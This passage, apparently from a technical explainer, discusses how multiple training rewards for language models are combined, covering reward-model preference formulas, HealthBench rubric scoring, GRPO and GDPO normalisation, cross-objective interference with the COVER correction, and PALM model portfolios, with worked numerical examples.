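A program can check some qualities, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. For others, developers often train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts people's judgements. As Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, explains, it learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. In the usual formula, which *LEMUR* also uses, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

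e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the score. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as closely as possible. Only the gap between two scores matters. A gap of 1 means that 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Suppose a developer trains separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and adds their scores. An answer that is 3 points ahead on helpfulness and 2 points behind on harmlessness wins by 1 point, even though 88% of people would judge the other answer safer. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that a weighted sum lets a high score on one value mask a critical violation of another, and they recommend constraints or strict priorities for the most serious cases. They tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting values,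 disagreement between stakeholders or missing information. By their criteria, only 13.7% of the answers handled the problem properly. They didn't compare different training rewards, so the result doesn't show that weighted sums caused the failures.

Training usually also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, multiplied by a coefficient β. Under the objective Song gives, the best policy multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 0.2 multiplies them by 7.4. Doubling every reward therefore changes the best policy unless the developer also doubles β. It did not change the delivery robot's best policy because there was no such penalty.

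### Reading a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria, each worth a set number of points. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, and each is worth between -10 and +10 points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

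The points imply exchange rates between criteria. One harmful statement worth -10 cancels two helpful ones worth +5 each, so an answer with all three scores zero, the same as an answer that meets none of the criteria. The points also imply a confidence threshold, like the one for abstaining. Adding a claim that earns 5 points if right and loses 10 if wrong raises the expected score only if the claim is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

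Dividing by a rubric's total positive points makes the effect of each point vary between conversations. A criterion worth -10 points lowers a conversation's score by 0.5 if the rubric has 20 positive points, but by only 0.1 if it has 100. The final score averages all conversations equally, so the same ten-point error lowers it five times as much in the first case.

The stage at which negative scores are raised to zero also matters. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* does this for each answer, so once an answer has reached zero, further harmful statements do not lower its score. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol differently, saying that single conversations can score below zero and only the overall average is raised to zero. A second harmful statement then still lowers the average, but good answers in other conversations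 can make up for it. A developer who used such a rubric as a training reward would need to choose between these rules deliberately.

### Different totals, the same lesson

GRPO, described earlier, normalises rewards within each group of answers to calculate each answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this normalisation creates equivalences the designer didn't choose.

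Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for having the right format, and the model produces two answers to each prompt.

| Totals of the two answers | Advantages under GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation | With each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | -0.71 and +0.71 | -0.5 and +0.5 | -0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | -0.71 and +0.71 | -1 and +1 | -1.41 and +1.41 |
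| 1 and 2 | -0.71 and +0.71 | -0.5 and +0.5 | -0.71 and +0.71 |

With the other common definition of the standard deviation, the GRPO values are -1 and +1. When the other answer in the pair meets neither goal, GRPO gives an answer that meets both goals the same credit as an answer that meets only one. GRPO still favours the better answer in every pair. But the model learns from many prompts at once, and a prompt where the better answer gained two points influences it no more than a prompt where the better answer gained one.

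Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the difference in this example. But when Liu and colleagues tried this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, 0% of the model's outputs had the correct format after training, compared with 76.3% under ordinary GRPO.

### Normalising each reward separately

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, as in the last column of the table. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

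Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can give different advantages to answers with equal total rewards, but one of their examples doesn't work. In it, two answers meet only the first goal and a third meets only the second goal. The two rewards are then exact opposites, so their normalised values cancel and every advantage is zero, just as under GRPO. The claim does hold for some larger groups. Suppose that in a group of four, one answer meets only the first goal, two meet only the second, and one meets neither. The advantage is then 0.63 for the answer that meets the first goal, 0.37 for each of the two that meet the second, and -1.37 for the one that meets neither.

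The first answer gets more credit because fewer answers met its goal. The relative weight GDPO gives each goal therefore depends on how often the model already meets it. If 1 answer in 16 is correct and 8 are within the length limit, being correct counts about twice as much as being short. Once 8 are correct, the two count equally. Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of each reward. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward ran from -3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so in a plain sum the full range of correctness counted six times as much as that of format. GDPO removes this difference, and a designer who wants it has to apply weights after the normalisation.

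In that task, average accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% with GRPO to 80.7% with GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.9% and formatting from 81.6% to 82.2%. These are averages over five training runs. Some of the gain in formatting might come from the larger effective weight on format, though that wouldn't explain why accuracy rose too.

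Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
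| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures for every model, but both methods reduced accuracy from its starting level in exchange for shorter answers. On easier tests the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In programming tasks with a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO but produced fewer errors and overlong answers.

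Other papers use the method, including *APE* (2026), which rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). This shows that people find the method practical, but doesn't independently confirm that it works better.

### Why lowering a weight may do nothing

To protect accuracy, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They explain that staying within the length limit is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns to do that first whatever the weights.

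The reward values may be another reason. Suppose a short answer is correct with probability p and a long one with probability q, and the length reward has weight w. Before normalisation, the short answer has an expected reward of p + w and the long one q, so exceeding the length limit raises the expected reward only if q > p + w. This is impossible at a weight of 1. Even at 0.5, the extra length must raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points.

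Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward, w, only for correct answers. If a short answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward becomes p(1 + w), so a long answer with probability q of being correct is better when q > p(1 + w). The table shows how high q must be when p is 30%.

| Weight on length | Length reward paid for any answer | Length reward paid only for correct answers |
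|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | 60% |
| 0.75 | Impossible | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 37.5% |

The change also ensures that a wrong answer earns nothing. Previously, with both weights at 1, a wrong answer within the limit earned the same reward as a correct answer over it.

With this reward and GDPO, the 7B model reached 57.7% on AIME, above its original 55.4%, and exceeded the length limit on 12.3% of answers. With the same reward, GRPO reached 53.3% and exceeded the limit on 29.2%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, so the weight was now a usable control. For rewards that aren't simply yes or no, the designer also has to choose how good an answer must be before the second reward counts.

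### When the total rises and an objective falls

An objective can get worse during training even though it has a positive weight and the total keeps rising. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this cross-objective interference. They prove that for a small update of size η,

change in an objective ≈ η × covariance of that objective's reward with the total

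where the covariance is measured over the model's own answers to each prompt and then averaged over prompts. It is positive if answers with higher totals also tend to do better on that objective. If it is negative, an update that raises the total lowers the objective.

Suppose correctness, brevity and clarity each have a weight of one third. At first, half of the model's answers are correct but long and unclear, and score 1/3. The other half are wrong but short and clear, and score 2/3. With η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^(1/3), or about 1.4. After ten updates, the average score has risen from 0.50 to 0.66, but accuracy has fallen from 50% to 3%. An answer that was correct, short and clear would score 1, but the model never produces one to learn from. Interference can therefore occur even when a single answer could meet every objective.

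Lu and Jiang observed a milder version on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They used three equally weighted yes-or-no rewards. The first was for a correct final answer. The second, for clarity, required a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". The third, for conciseness, went to answers shorter than the average length of all training answers so far, so the limit fell as the answers got shorter.

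When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on all three rewards, its accuracy peaked at about 50% and ended at 35.9%, while its average answer shrank to 113 tokens. When trained on accuracy alone, it ended at 53.5% and averaged 505 tokens per answer. Both final accuracies were far above the original 2%, so training on the combined reward still greatly improved the model's mathematics before it began trading accuracy for the other rewards.

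The problem also appeared in other tasks. Rewarding another model for passing tests and for brevity shortened its programs from 73 to 19 tokens but lowered the share that passed from 56.5% to 42.4%. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their content.

Interference also depended heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang compared ten ways of combining the rewards on three small models and found interference in 19 of the 30 runs. Of those, 18 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 74% to 51% on Ministral-8B but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B.

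The covariance explanation is a theorem about one small training step, and it doesn't account for all of these falls. In the main MATH-500 experiment, the covariance between accuracy and the total reward was negative on almost none of the training prompts, yet accuracy still fell well below its peak. Lu and Jiang acknowledge the mismatch and offer a second explanation, in which training can stall at solutions that favour the easy objectives, depending on the model's internal structure. This might explain why models differ, but Lu and Jiang couldn't check it directly because calculating the quantities involved takes too much computation for modern models.

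### Raising the weight of a neglected objective

The proposed correction, COVER, tracks a running average of each objective's covariance with the training signal. Whenever this average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. The designer chooses the targets instead of the final weights.

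On MATH-500, the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B depended on the target for accuracy. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Target | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from peak, in points | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sum) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 | 0.946 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 | 0.859 |

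A target of 0.15, at the upper end of the covariance's usual range, made little difference. Targets of 0.20 and above helped, but the covariance never reached them. COVER therefore raised the weight on accuracy at every step, much like a schedule that steadily increases one weight. Lu and Jiang compared COVER with other fixed weights only on a different task, so it isn't clear how much of the gain on MATH-500 would have come from a larger fixed weight on accuracy.

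COVER works best when an objective declines gradually. In the programming task, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 percentage points, with some loss of conciseness. It couldn't prevent the collapse in summarisation, where much of the damage happened within ten steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 29.9% to 44.9%, but results at higher targets were erratic.

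### Fixed weights, moving weights and thresholds

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Lu and Jiang trained on three objectives here too, and the trade-offs can be calculated from their reward definitions. One reward is the fraction of instructions that the answer follows. The helpfulness reward is the number of words divided by 150, up to a maximum of 1. With equal weights, and leaving conciseness aside, an extra 75 words make up for breaking one of two instructions. Few users would accept that trade, though Lu and Jiang justify the word count by citing evidence that most reward gains in training for helpfulness come from longer answers.

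The table compares several methods on this task. Lu and Jiang had developed one of them, dynamic weighting, earlier with other colleagues. The multipliers work like those for constrained problems, an approach that Ted Moskovitz and colleagues had used for language models in 2024.

| Method | What the designer sets | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fixed weights | The weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
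| Fixed weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 | The weights | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Dynamic weighting | The rule for changing the weights | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 |
| Multipliers | A threshold for each constraint | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| COVER | Covariance targets | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

Moving the fixed weights towards helpfulness gained the equivalent of about 36 words per answer, while the share of instructions followed fell by nearly 7 percentage points. The designer can judge this trade-off without knowing what a weight of 0.45 means. Equal weights, dynamic weighting and COVER gave almost the same results, with differences within the variation between runs.

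The model trained with multipliers followed the most instructions but missed its conciseness requirement of 0.85. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, multipliers gave slightly higher accuracy than COVER, but the answers were three to four times as long. A threshold expresses what the designer wants more directly than a weight, but training may fail to meet it. The conciseness scores are hard to compare across methods, because each method's answers are judged against the average length of its own earlier answers. This is one test of one implementation and doesn't settle how well multipliers work for language models in general.

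### Several models instead of one

A developer may not know which reward weights are right before seeing the models they produce. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a small portfolio of models and choosing among them afterwards. The paper's algorithm, PALM, is designed to produce a portfolio that contains a nearly optimal model for every possible weighting of the rewards.

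1. It makes a grid of weightings, with finer spacing where a small change in a weight is large in relative terms.
2. It trains a model for one weighting at a time, and skips any weighting for which it can prove that an existing model is good enough.
3. It removes models that the rest of the portfolio makes unnecessary.

The proofs in the second step often rely on a simple bound. Suppose the best possible helpfulness score is 0.8 and the best possible harmlessness score is 0.6. With equal weights, no model can score above 0.7, the average of the two. If the model trained for helpfulness already scores 0.68 under equal weights, it is within 3% of the best possible score, so PALM doesn't need to train another one.

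PALM can save a great deal of training. In a task with four rewards, the grid contained 14,911 weightings, but PALM trained only 11 or 12 models and kept 5. In a task with two rewards, it saved only 20% of the training runs. Its portfolios generally came closer to the best possible totals than portfolios of the same size with evenly spaced or random weights. However, PALM trained more models than these simpler methods, which trained only the ones they kept.

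Evenly spaced weights can produce models that behave almost identically, because behaviour doesn't change smoothly with the weights. In one example, Kim and colleagues asked models with different weights on two safety-related rewards whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The model with equal weights answered almost exactly like the one trained only on the second reward. The model with the weights computed by PALM, about 0.70 and 0.30, gave a clearly different answer.

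The designer still sets the reward functions and the tolerance for how far a model may fall short of the best total, and somebody has to pick a model. Because the tolerance applies to the total, a model can stay within it despite a large loss on an objective with a small weight. If the best total is 0.9 and the tolerance is 5%, the total may fall by 0.045. With a weight of 0.1 on harmlessness, the harmlessness reward could fall by 0.45 if the other rewards stayed the same. PALM also trains only on weighted sums, so it cannot aim for a balanced policy that no weighting selects.

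### The case for a plain weighted sum

A fixed weighted sum is the easiest method to implement and explain. It needs no targets, thresholds or update rules, and a developer can calculate its exchange rates before training. GDPO and COVER also train on a single number for each answer, but their exchange rates change during training, which makes the rates harder to determine.

More elaborate methods can also be less stable. On IFEval, two of the ten methods that Lu and Jiang tested collapsed, one to one-token answers and the other to answers of the maximum length. Only equal weights, dynamic weighting and COVER kept all three objectives above 0.69.

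A plain sum also works well when the objectives improve together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 83.0% for COVER, and both had perfect clarity scores. When Lu and Jiang repeated the MATH-500 experiments with GRPO instead of a simpler training algorithm, COVER did no better than the plain sum on any of the three small models. They didn't include GDPO in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether normalising the rewards separately would have prevented the interference.

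The evidence is weakest for harmlessness. Lu and Jiang found no interference when they combined harmlessness with helpfulness and conciseness, but the model already scored 0.999 on harmlessness before training. Their classifier detects toxic language rather than compliance with dangerous requests, so a polite answer that helps someone do harm could still receive a near-perfect score.
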